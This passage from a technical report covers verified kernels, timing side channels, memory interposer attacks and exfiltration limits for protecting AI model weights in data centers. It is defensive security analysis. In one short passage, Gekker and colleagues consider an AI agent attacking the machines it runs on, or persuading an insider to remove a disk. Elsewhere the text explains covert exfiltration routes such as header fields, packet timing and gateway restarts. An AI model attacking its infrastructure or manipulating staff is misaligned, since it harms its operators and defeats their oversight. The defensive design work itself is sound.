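where "ways" is the number of places in which the cache can put any one piece of data. The Intel processor in the tests had an 8-way second-level (L2) cache of 256 kilobytes and 4-kilobyte pages, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colors. Its first-level (L1) data cache had 32 kilobytes and also 8 ways, which gives only one color. The kernel can't divide that cache and has to clear it.

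Ge and colleagues then built a sender and a receiver for each channel and measured how much information got through. The table gives results for the Intel processor in thousandths of a bit per attempt. Random noise makes even a closed channel appear to leak slightly, so a result indicates a leak only if it exceeds the noise limit.

| Channel | Without protection | With time protection | Noise limit |
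| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Record of past branches | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The leak through the L2 cache remained. Ge and colleagues traced most of it to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. Software could not reset the prefetcher without clearing the whole cache hierarchy.

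A separate test showed why each domain needs its own kernel. With colored memory but a shared kernel, a sender could transmit 395 bits a second by choosing which system calls to make, enough to send a 256-bit key in about two thirds of a second. With separate kernels, the measuring tool could no longer detect the channel.

With this protection and half the cache for each domain, an old set of benchmark programs ran on average 3.4 percent slower on the Intel processor and 1.1 percent slower on an Arm one, with a worst case of about 11 percent. The design also blocks Spectre attacks between domains. It doesn't stop related attacks such as Meltdown, in which the processor runs ahead and bypasses its own memory protection, so stopping those requires better hardware.

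### Hardware that can forget

Closing the remaining leaks requires a processor that can reset all its hidden state on command. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added an instruction for this, `fence.t`, to a simple open-source RISC-V core in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*.

Fast processors are harder to reset because programs depend on some of their hidden state. These processors keep moving a program's values between physical registers and track them in an internal table. That table affects timing, but erasing it would lose the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, solved this on a commercial RISC-V design by adding only one new instruction and having software copy the registers to memory, clear everything and load them back.

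In tests, adding a processor instruction stopped all measurable leakage through three channels that had leaked heavily, and slowed programs by 1.0 percent on average. The tests ran an experimental version of seL4 on a reprogrammable chip at 50 megahertz. As far as the published work shows, no mainstream server processor has an equivalent instruction, so a buyer can't just switch this protection on.

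### What researchers have proved about time protection

The first obstacle to a proof is that nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly what a modern processor does with memory. It reorders reads and writes, and it chooses which data to drop from the cache by rules that are usually secret. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoid this by collecting every address that a domain might touch and ignoring the order. The main thing to prove is then

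`touched addresses ⊆ addresses belonging to that domain`

If this holds, the domain stays in its own part of the cache whatever order the processor uses. The order still affects the small caches on the core, but the kernel clears those at every switch.

Under the theorem, any kernel provides time protection if its model tracks which addresses are touched and meets certain security conditions, and if the hardware can clear or divide everything it shares. The theorem covers only a single core and domains that never communicate.

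The proof work also exposed a flaw in the 2019 design. Ge and colleagues had tried to meet their third requirement by reading all the shared kernel data at each switch, so that the cache would always end up in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this unless one knows the processor's rule for dropping data from the cache.

Applying the theorem to seL4 has taken longer than planned. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September, Sison (2026) explained that the original method still broke existing proofs in at least 685 places after the first repairs. The team now fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. That proof is in progress for seL4's abstract specification, and work on the C code has only begun. Heiser (2024) wrote on the seL4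 mailing list that time protection was still experimental and not part of the main kernel.

Two limits matter a great deal for an AI server, and one concerns communication. Suppose Network may write requests into memory that Weights can read, but no information may flow back. When Weights reads a request, it changes what is in the cache, and Network can detect this by timing its own access. This leaks information as the "full" mailbox did, but without the kernel returning a message. Copying requests between separate memory areas at a domain switch closes the channel but adds roughly 19 to 34 percent overhead per page, according to Sison. The team is now trying a research processor that can clear just one part of its cache.

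The other limit is that two domains running at the same time on different cores can signal to each other by slowing down the connections they share. When Ge and colleagues wrote, no mainstream processor could divide those connections between domains. They knew of no way to use this channel to steal data from a program that wasn't deliberately sending it, so a cloud provider worried about customers spying on each other can largely ignore it. But a company worried about malicious code inside the partition that holds its weights would have to let only one domain run at a time across all cores, or put the two domains on separate machines.

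### Physical attacks on memory

Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from whoever runs the machine. In 2025, researchers broke several versions of it using an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module.

The Hacker News (2025) describes Battering RAM, which uses cheap custom hardware that behaves normally while the machine starts and then redirects memory accesses. This let researchers corrupt or replay encrypted data on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap only observes memory traffic. According to Intel (2025), researchers used it to build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original ones.

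Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. SecurityWeek reports that it works against Intel's and AMD's latest protections for virtual machines and also breaks attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because the attestation relies on those protections. A customer who checks the attestation might send a model to a machine that isn't protecting it.

Intel points out that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks require direct access to the hardware. Confidential computing therefore still helps a company with its own guarded building against remote intruders. It is less useful to a company that rents servers and relies on it to avoid trusting their owner, who has physical access. The kernel's proofs don't cover these attacks in either case because they assume untampered hardware, so guards, locked racks and inspections have to prevent tampering.

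### Red teams against verified aircraft

The best-known attempt to attack a system built on seL4 was part of HACMS, a program DARPA began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

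The hired attackers, known as a red team, first took over the unmodified quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software with formally verified components and languages that rule out common mistakes. The red team had six weeks and the complete source code but failed to take control.

The helicopter test was closer to how a company might use a verified kernel, because most of the existing software stayed. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and ran older code inside virtual machines. They gave the red team full control of the virtual machine that handled the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The attackers could not get out of it or disrupt the helicopter. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* quotes one attacker as saying it might be hard even to imagine a way to try attacking a full deployment of HACMS technology.

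The HACMS trials are good evidence that the isolation works in practice, since the attackers started with source code and a foothold, which is more than most intruders have. But they had six weeks, which is short compared with a state's top-priority operation, and the people who reported the result had also run the program. The attackers were trying to control an aircraft, so the trials tested integrity and availability much more than confidentiality, the property that protects model weights. HACMS also changed programming languages and system design as well as the kernel, so the trials don't establish how much seL4 contributed to the result.

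### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers read and tested the code, concentrating on what the proofs assumed.

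"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In one of these, a client could insert an extra command into a request because that code packed messages incorrectly. The other five were in specifications and verification tools. One tool could report success when the prover had crashed.

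The researchers then built a toolkit to test these boundaries, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Fairly ordinary testing could therefore find most of the bugs that remained in the verified systems, once someone knew to test these boundaries.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compare verified and unverified code more directly in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and ran the outputs. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

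CompCert, the verified compiler, also had bugs, but in different places from the other compilers. Some were in its front end, which reads the source code and which its proof did not then cover. Others arose because its model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor doesn't have. After its developers fixed the front-end bugs, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no case in which the development version silently produced a wrong program. Every other compiler in the study had such errors in its optimizer.

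Neither study involved an attacker. Random programs rarely resemble the input a skilled attacker would design, and the three distributed systems were research prototypes that nobody had strong reasons to break. Few verified systems have faced determined attackers for years, so their good record partly reflects how little attackers have tried to break them. The location of the bugs is more informative than their number. In both studies, the bugs were in unverified code, specifications, hardware models and tools, so an auditor should look there first.

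### An auditor's checklist

Suppose a vendor offers a 64-core Intel server that runs "the formally verified seL4 microkernel" and isolates customers with virtual machines. An auditor could check the claim as follows.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Result for this server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What exactly is proved? | The theorem and the code it covers | Functional correctness of the C code; no security proof for x86 |
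| Does the product match a verified configuration? | Build settings and a list of changes | No: many cores, hypervisor mode and the IOMMU are all outside the proof |
| Can an outsider rerun the proof? | Proof files, with no skipped steps or unexplained axioms | Yes for standard seL4; the vendor's changes need their own proof |
| Does the proof reach the running program? | A binary proof, or a reason to trust the compiler | No binary proof for x86 |
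| Who sets up the system? | Every capability after startup, checked against the theorem's conditions | The vendor must supply this |
| What else can write to memory? | All DMA devices and embedded processors, and what limits each | The IOMMU, with unverified code controlling it |
| What can timing reveal? | Which hardware the partitions share, and measurements of leaks | Time protection is experimental, and the tested Intel chip still leaked |
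| Who can touch the machine? | Access records, inspections and tamper detection | Depends on the site |
| Who has attacked the unverified parts? | Test reports on drivers, boot code and message handling | The vendor must supply this |
| What happens after an update? | A new proof run for each release | The vendor must commit to it |

The server may still be safer than one running Linux, because much less of its code has full privileges. But the vendor should describe it as running an unverified configuration of seL4, and the auditor should test the rest of its isolation as they would for ordinary software.

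## Using a verified kernel in an AI data center

When an AI company installs a verified hypervisor, the proof covers only one of the server's layers, of which there are at least seven. The weights pass through most of the other layers, usually unencrypted. To see how much the proof helps protect the weights, we can follow one request through the server and ask at each layer who could copy the weights and where they could send them.

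### One request, layer by layer

A user's question reaches the network card as encrypted packets, and the card writes them into the server's memory. The host operating system, usually Linux, identifies which virtual machine the packets belong to, and the hypervisor controls which memory that virtual machine can read. Inside the virtual machine, the serving software decrypts the question, turns it into tokens and groups it with other users' questions so that the GPU can process them together. The GPU driver puts the tokens in a buffer and notifies the GPU.

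On the GPU, small control processors run the manufacturer's firmware, which schedules the work. Thousands of arithmetic units then read the weights from the GPU's own memory and compute the next token. The answer travels back by the same route.

The weights followed much of the same path when the server started. They came off a disk encrypted, the serving software decrypted them in main memory, and the driver copied them to the GPU, where they stay unencrypted for as long as the service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the calculation needs direct access to every weight, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers can't yet handle models of this size.

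The GPUs also have to read much of the model again for every new token. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can read about 22 terabytes of memory a second, so eight of them could read a 1-terabyte model in about six milliseconds.

| Layer | Can it read the weights? | What a verified hypervisor adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network card | Only if it can reach the memory that holds them | Limits the card's reach, using the IOMMU |
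| Host operating system | On an ordinary server, yes | Takes away its access to guests' memory |
| Hypervisor | Yes, it can give itself any page | The proof covers this code |
| Serving software | Yes, it loads them | Confines the program but doesn't check it |
| GPU driver | Yes, it copies them to the GPU | Confines the driver but doesn't check it |
| GPU firmware | Yes | Limits what the GPU can reach in main memory |
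| Accelerator memory | It holds them, unencrypted | Nothing |

The second row describes a large gain, which SeKVM and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine already provide. The weights are nearly always in the parts of the system listed in the last four rows, and the proof covers none of the code there.

### The GPU driver and firmware

The driver is the hardest of these layers to trust, because it is large and changes with each generation of chips. The firmware is smaller, but normally only the manufacturer has its source code, so nobody else could prove much about it.

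Little of this part of the stack has been formally verified. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes years of work on GPUVerify, a tool that tries to prove that GPU programs have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. The tool focused on this one narrow property so that it could run almost automatically. Donaldson later turned to testing GPU compilers with random programs because, unlike proof, it worked on very large systems.

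Donaldson has returned to proof now that AI models have become good at writing it. The Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to build verified software for serving language models. Its plans include keeping customers apart on a shared GPU. That would fill in part of the serving-software row, but it is still only a plan.

Until somebody verifies the driver, the best option is to limit the damage it can do. The IOMMU does half of this. It sits between the GPU and main memory and looks up every address the GPU uses in a table that the kernel controls:

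`GPU reads page 112 → allowed (a buffer it shares with the driver)`
`GPU writes page 7 → refused (kernel memory)`

The driver often needs to share new buffers with the GPU, so it must be able to request new entries in the IOMMU table. Before adding an entry, the kernel must check that the driver owns the pages being shared. When the kernel later takes a page back, it must also clear the old entry from the IOMMU's cache, as it does with the processor's TLB. A mistake in either step would give the GPU access to somebody else's memory, so proving these few operations correct is more urgent than proving the rest of the device code.

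The other half is to move the driver out of the kernel into its own partition. GPU manufacturers write their server drivers mainly for Linux, so in practice this partition would be a Linux virtual machine with direct control of the GPU. In the server with Network, Weights and Gate, the Weights partition would split in two:

`Network → Serving ↔ Driver ↔ GPU`
`Serving → Gate → Network`

Suppose an attacker sends a request that exploits a bug in the serving software and then another in the GPU driver. On an ordinary server, the attacker then controls the kernel, and therefore the network card, the disks and the logs. With the verified kernel, the attacker controls only the GPU and a shared buffer, because the driver has no capability to the network card and the IOMMU blocks the GPU from accessing other components' memory.

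But the weights are on the GPU, so this attacker can read all of them. Confining the driver protects the rest of the machine but doesn't hide the weights from the driver. The attacker still has no direct way to send them out. The security of the weights then depends mostly on Gate, since everything that leaves has to go through it.

The host's IOMMU has a limitation too, because traffic on the direct links between GPUs doesn't pass through it. Large models use these links to run on many GPUs at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the links out of their analysis. The gap may not matter much on a server that runs only one company's model, because every GPU on the link holds part of the same secret. It would matter on a server that gave neighboring GPUs to different customers.

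### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies the same principle to a whole building. It proposes facilities that only run trained models and that meet Security Level 5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states. The design combines strict partitioning, one-way links called data diodes, and formally verified protocols for traffic between the partitions, or "realms", to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the users' data.

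A data diode is usually an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back over the fiber, whatever software either side runs. On an ordinary network connection, even one that carries data mainly one way, the receiver acknowledges what it gets, and those acknowledgments can leak a secret just as the mailbox did when it returned "full". Messages can be lost over a diode, as they could with the mailbox that always returned "sent", so the sender has to repeat messages or add spare data for repairing errors.

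An inference service has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs a link in each direction. One arrangement would be

`users → diode → request checker → model → answer checker → diode → users`

Two diodes in a ring allow the same overall traffic as one cable, but each direction has a single point of entry where a small program can inspect everything. No hidden replies flow back past that program.

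Formally verified protocols matter at these points. The request checker reads data that an attacker wrote, which makes it a common place for intruders to break in. It would be useful to prove that the checker accepts only messages of a fixed form and never treats any part of a message as a command. This would be far easier than verifying a network stack that has to support every feature of the internet.

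RAND describes the method as running from concept to circuit, with minimal, purpose-built features and formal methods for the components that need high assurance. This fits the record of verification so far, because it builds the facility around small parts that can be proved correct.

In return, RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and entry for only a few people. A model that can't reach the internet can't browse the web or work in a customer's systems, which rules out much of what people now use AI agents for. Fixed software means slower bug fixes and probably older models. Restricted access makes it harder to replace broken GPUs. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

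In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) face similar choices in designing an AI data center that has to withstand attacks by a state. They start with the losses the owner can't accept rather than a list of threats. They then weigh protection against the facility's mission, with trade-offs including availability, connectivity, the movement of materials and the presence of people.

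According to RAND, companies could build such facilities today with proven technologies. This claim is plausible for the diodes and the partitioning, which don't depend on new research. It is harder to judge for the whole facility, because RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, and a red team can't attack the design until a prototype exists.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Nobody can write a precise rule for which answers Gate should let through, but a limit on the number of bytes is a cruder rule that is easy to write. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among its suggested verification projects network equipment with a guarantee that a machine, a program or an AI agent can't upload more than a set amount of data.

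The limit works because weights are very large and answers are small. At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days to send out. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take about 3.2 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Models often still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. The operator also needs enough bandwidth to serve users. A token is roughly 4 bytes of text, so an answer arriving at 50 tokens a second uses about 200 bytes a second.

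| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 250 gigabytes | Users it can serve at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 50 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 5,000 |
| 200 megabytes a second | 83 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 million |

These times are for a thief who takes the entire allowance, which would leave users without answers, and someone would notice. A more careful thief who took a tenth of the 1-megabyte allowance would need 116 days for the full terabyte, or 29 for the compressed version.

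So the limit suits a government office or a company's own research staff, but does little to protect a popular chatbot. A public service could split its users among many sites, each with a low limit, but a thief who broke into all of them could collect a different piece of the model from each.

### What the gateway must be proved to do

The usual way to enforce a rate is to keep an allowance that grows steadily up to a maximum, called the burst:

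`each second: allowance = min(burst, allowance + rate)`
`forward a message of n bytes only if n ≤ allowance; then allowance = allowance − n`

The guarantee we want is that, for every period of `t` whole seconds,

`bytes sent ≤ burst + rate × t`

The allowance is at most `burst` at the start of the period and grows by at most `rate × t` during it. Each byte sent reduces the allowance by one, and the allowance never drops below zero, so the gateway can send at most `burst + rate × t` bytes in that period.

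The argument does not cover gateway restarts. Suppose the burst is 10 megabytes and the gateway starts with a full allowance. An attacker who can crash it every two seconds gets 10 megabytes each time, or 5 megabytes a second, and the terabyte leaves in 2.3 days instead of 11.6. The allowance has to start at zero, and the theorem has to cover restarts. The theorem also has to cover the clock, because an attacker can make it run fast if the gateway sets its time from the network.

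Which bytes the gateway counts matters just as much. An internet packet has a header as well as contents, and one common header field is a 16-bit identification number that the sender can choose. If the gateway counted only the contents, malicious code could send a million empty packets a second with two stolen bytes in each header. This would leak 2 megabytes a second, 200 times the stricter limit in the table, without using any of the allowance.

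Packet timing can also carry data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway device that removes both kinds of channel. A simple way to do this is to replace the original headers with new ones and send fixed-size messages on a fixed schedule, with padding when there is no data to send.

These protections fail if data can leave the building by another route. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper on devices for checking compliance with AI treaties, says that network taps must likewise intercept all or almost all communication. Many servers have a separate network port that administrators use to restart them remotely. If one of these ports were overlooked, the terabyte could leave through it in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. Gekker and colleagues also propose verifying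 network configurations and routing. Here, that would mean proving that every path from a GPU to the outside world goes through the gateway.

The gateway is probably the best place in an AI data center for today's verified kernels. It needs one core, two network drivers and a configuration that never changes, so most of seL4's gaps on servers don't matter there. The integrity proof shows that a hijacked driver can't change the allowance. The confidentiality proof requires drivers to keep checking their cards instead of using interrupts. That would be a problem on a fast network, but 1 megabyte a second is only about 700 full-sized packets. The program that keeps the allowance would still need its own proof. The gateway would also need either an IOMMU or network cards that can't write to memory by themselves, which are practical at this speed.

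At the lowest bandwidth limit, the designers might not need the kernel's proof. A serial link with its speed fixed in hardware at 115,200 bits per second can carry only about 11.5 kilobytes per second, whatever software runs on either end.

### What the gateway doesn't stop

A byte limit protects only large files. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 256-bit encryption key leaves in about 3 milliseconds, and that key is all a thief with an encrypted copy of the weights needs. Ten megabytes of training code would take 17 minutes, and a private conversation less than a second. The limit therefore helps protect the weights but does almost nothing for the code, the architecture or users' data. It doesn't protect the model's integrity either, since an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behavior has to send data in, not out.

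Even for the model itself, the limit leaves several routes open:

- An insider can carry a disk out of the building, or connect a cable that isn't on the plan.
- Someone with a stolen administrator's password can raise the limit, unless changing it requires being physically at the device.
- The thief can look for another copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection of a running model, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops.
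- A customer can copy much of what the model does by training another model on its answers.

The last route is through the gateway itself, where a customer can use the service's answers to make an inexact copy of the model. The gateway can send about 216 million tokens a day at 10 kilobytes a second, or about 22 billion at 1 megabyte a second, though one customer would normally get only part of that capacity. The questions and answers are ordinary, and every component meets its specification. No rate limit can stop this copying without also stopping the service, so the operator has to monitor who is asking what.

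Gekker and colleagues also consider the model itself as an attacker. An AI agent with access to internal tools could attack the machines it runs on, either because somebody manipulated it or because its goals went wrong. The gateway handles this case as well as any other, since it treats everything inside as hostile. But an agent could also use a stolen password, and although it can't carry a disk out itself, it might persuade an insider to do so.

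### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent the hypervisor from reading a guest's memory, rather than proving that the hypervisor won't. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, turns off debugging tools that could be used to inspect it, and produces the attestation.

Attestation matters most when the weights arrive. A typical sequence looks like this:

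1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software before running it.
2. The hardware signs the list of hashes with a secret key built into the chip.
3. A separate key service compares the list with the versions that the model's owner has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights, and only the enclave can use it.

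The enclave also has to include the GPU, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include it. In one, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes on encrypted data that it can't read. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The processor's enclave can also be extended to accelerators that have no protection of their own.

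How useful a verified hypervisor is depends on where the weights can be decrypted. If only the GPU can decrypt them, the host software never has access to the unencrypted weights, and the hypervisor matters mainly for integrity and availability. The confidentiality of the weights then depends on the GPU's firmware and hardware, which outsiders can't verify. If the main processor also handles unencrypted weights in an enclave, whatever keeps other software out of that enclave matters much more.

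All three major cloud companies now sell some version of confidential computing. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18 percent of organizations used it in production and another 57 percent were testing it. But it shifts trust to the chip manufacturer, and the physical attacks with memory interposers have defeated its protections on several products. Administrators outside the enclave may also be able to shut the service down, copy it or change its security settings, even if they can't read the weights.

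Attestation and verification answer different needs, and each has a gap where the other is strong. Take the faulty memory check from the first section, which approves a write near the top of the address range. An enclave running that code would produce a perfectly valid attestation, because the hash shows only which program is running. A company with a proof of the repaired version has the opposite difficulty, since its customers can't tell whether its servers actually run that version. Joining the two requires three statements:

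`proof: this source code meets the specification`
`build: this source code produces the program with hash H`
`attestation: this machine is running the program with hash H`

seL4 has no proof covering the compiled binary for the processors in most servers, so a customer has to trust the compiler. The customer should at least be able to rebuild the program and get the same hash.

RAND's 2024 study is compatible with this combination. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, the study strongly recommends that the top two security levels use confidential computing that protects against physical attacks and runs code specified, audited and signed in advance. The audit must establish that the enclave uses the weights only for the AI workload and doesn't leak them. A machine-checked proof could do part of that audit better than a person reading code.

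The combination also makes some attacks harder than either method alone. Attacks on enclaves often begin by taking control of the hypervisor, which is difficult when the hypervisor is verified. If an intruder gets control anyway, the enclave's memory is still encrypted. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes extending attestation to an entire data center, together with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check.

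### What experts would work on first

Experts have ranked confidential computing somewhat above formal verification in importance. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, then held a workshop to refine the results. Confidential computing ranked fourth of the 18 areas in the agenda, a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. Ninth is a respectable rank for a technique that few AI companies use.

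The agenda discloses that some of its writers have an interest in it. One co-founded a startup whose products fit the recommendation on formal verification, and others work for Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs. RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had affected the recommendations.

The most important research is not necessarily the best place to spend money. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists which AI research was important and where $10 million over two years would make real progress. The specialists rated confidential computing highly on importance but not on progress. That seems reasonable, since much of the remaining work is in chips, and $10 million pays for little chip design.

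RAND has also studied verification on its own, in a June 2026 report by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving that examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) put the report up for public discussion.

A company can start with confidential computing and, at the same time, build a narrow gateway on an existing verified kernel. It does not need to wait for a verified layer under its GPUs.

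### Why training is harder

The gateway depends almost entirely on inference having small outputs and stable software, and training has neither. In a common training method, groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the weights, and these corrections take up about as much space as the weights. VentureBeat lists a single Rubin GPU's link to its neighbors at 3.6 terabytes a second, which could carry the corrections for a 1-terabyte model in about 0.3 seconds. A gateway limited to 1 megabyte a second would need 11.6 days for each step, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

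The gateway therefore can't stand between the groups, and the protected zone has to include the whole cluster. Every machine in it can reach the weights over a very fast network, so an intruder who takes over one machine may be able to collect the rest of the model from the others. Part of the reason is that the architecture of AI data centers comes from high-performance computing, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Scientific supercomputers put speed first, and their designers could often assume that machines in the same system trusted each other.

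Frequent code changes are the other difficulty. An inference service can run the same program for months, which leaves time to prove properties of it and approve its hash. Researchers change training code every day, and they need to look at the weights and intermediate results when a run goes wrong. Each code change would require a new approval, and sometimes a new proof. A company could keep only the lowest layers fixed, such as the hypervisor and the gateway, and let researchers change everything above them. The proofs would then remain valid, but they would guarantee only confinement, and anyone who could edit the training code could still alter the model.

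Training also writes full copies of the weights to storage at regular intervals, so that a failure doesn't waste weeks of work. Moving the finished model out of the training site requires either a deliberate exception to the output limit or an encrypted disk that people carry between buildings, with the key traveling separately. Loading it into an inference site can be quick, since a 10-gigabit diode pointing inwards would carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

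Gekker and colleagues note that a company's own use of AI is easier to secure than a public cloud in one respect, because a company running its own models can inspect the traffic inside its data center, while a cloud provider has to keep customers' traffic secret from its own staff. The company can look for weights moving toward machines that don't need them. The verified part could then be the monitor and its logs, which are much smaller than the training system being monitored.

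## Estimating the cost of verification and deployment

An operator who wants a verified hypervisor or gateway pays for the first proof and for repairing it whenever the code changes. The operator also pays for porting to new hardware, work on drivers and applications, and slower performance. Few people can do any of this work. AI has made the first proof much cheaper over the past year. The other costs have changed less, and they make up most of the total on a large cluster.

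### What seL4's proof cost

seL4 is the best guide to costs before AI because its developers recorded their effort. In their 2009 paper, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues put the design and programming at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20. Nine of those 20 years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, which left 11 for seL4 itself. Almost 8 of the 11 went into linking the two specifications, and less than 3 into the C code.

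Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of C is about half a working day per line. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) cites the project's finding that its engineers spent about ten times as long proving as designing and programming, and says that kind of overhead is why such methods stayed extremely niche.

At $150,000 per person-year, the full 22.2 person-years would cost $3.3 million, or about $380 a line. The developers give a figure of just under $400 a line and compare it with about $1,000 for conventional high-assurance software. In 2009 they used a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for certification at EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria grade. At that rate, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $87 million.

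On either comparison figure, proving seL4 cost less than certifying a similar kernel conventionally, and it gave a stronger guarantee about the code. The two figures differ tenfold, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Wages have since risen. At $400,000 per person-year, a plausible rate for a specialist in 2026, the same work would cost $8.9 million, or about $1,000 a line.

The developers expected a second kernel to take less effort, with about 6 person-years for the proof and 2 for the kernel. That would be only twice the 4 person-years that a standard estimating tool gave for an ordinary kernel without a proof. Later projects, such as CertiKOS and SeKVM, reported even less effort.

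### Keeping the proof current

A proof applies to one version of the code. How much it costs to repair depends less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it disturbs, as three changes to seL4 illustrate:

| Change | Effect on the code | Effort to repair the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day's work | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | 12 percent of the Haskell prototype changed, 37 percent added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
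| Single-use capabilities for replying to a message | Less than 5 percent | About 1 person-year |

The third change was small but took a lot of work to verify because the kernel now had to create and delete capabilities while sending a message. Many invariants depended on this happening only in a few carefully controlled places. Some properties the new code needed turned out to be false, so the group had to change the invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

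AI now does some of this work. Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof assistant, reports that Ilya Sergey at the National University of Singapore verified part of the programming language Move in 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies. Son Ho at Microsoft says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Proofs there for the SymCrypt cryptography library adapt when the code is rewritten.

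Langley also expects AI to make careful proof design less important. seL4's engineers had to structure their proofs so that a later change wouldn't break too much. If a model can write a new proof overnight, nobody needs to preserve the old one. The new proof still has to be small enough to check, because checking a complicated proof can use vast amounts of memory.

### New hardware and lost speed

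Moving a kernel to another processor family means describing new instructions, page tables and interrupt hardware, then repairing every proof that depends on them. AI has made this much easier for cryptographic code. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly, with Lean proofs, for six instruction sets, including x86, Arm and RISC-V. For each algorithm on each instruction set, the proof shows that the assembly computes the right answer and takes the same time whatever the secret is.

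A kernel is harder to port than a cryptography library. An encryption routine only transforms data, while a kernel also changes the address translation tables that its own reads and writes go through. An operator shouldn't assume that all of a kernel's proofs still apply after the code is ported. seL4's x86 port, for example, lacks security proofs.

A slowdown matters only in proportion to how much a machine uses the affected code. seL4's milder compiler setting makes kernel calls 25 percent slower, but a program that spends 2 percent of its time in the kernel would run only about half a percent slower.

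Proof can also make software faster. Verified Garbage reports that its library can use assembly too intricate for a person to review, because the proof rules out mistakes. It benchmarks the library against OpenSSL, the standard open-source cryptography library, and describes the performance as exceptional. Proof could let kernel programmers use such assembly too.

### Drivers, applications and people

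seL4 doesn't offer programs the interface that Linux does. An operator must either rewrite software for it or run that software in a Linux virtual machine, as the engineers on the HACMS helicopter did. For a GPU driver with millions of lines, the virtual machine is the only affordable choice. Someone still has to write and test the code that shares buffers between partitions, requests IOMMU entries and restarts a driver after a crash.

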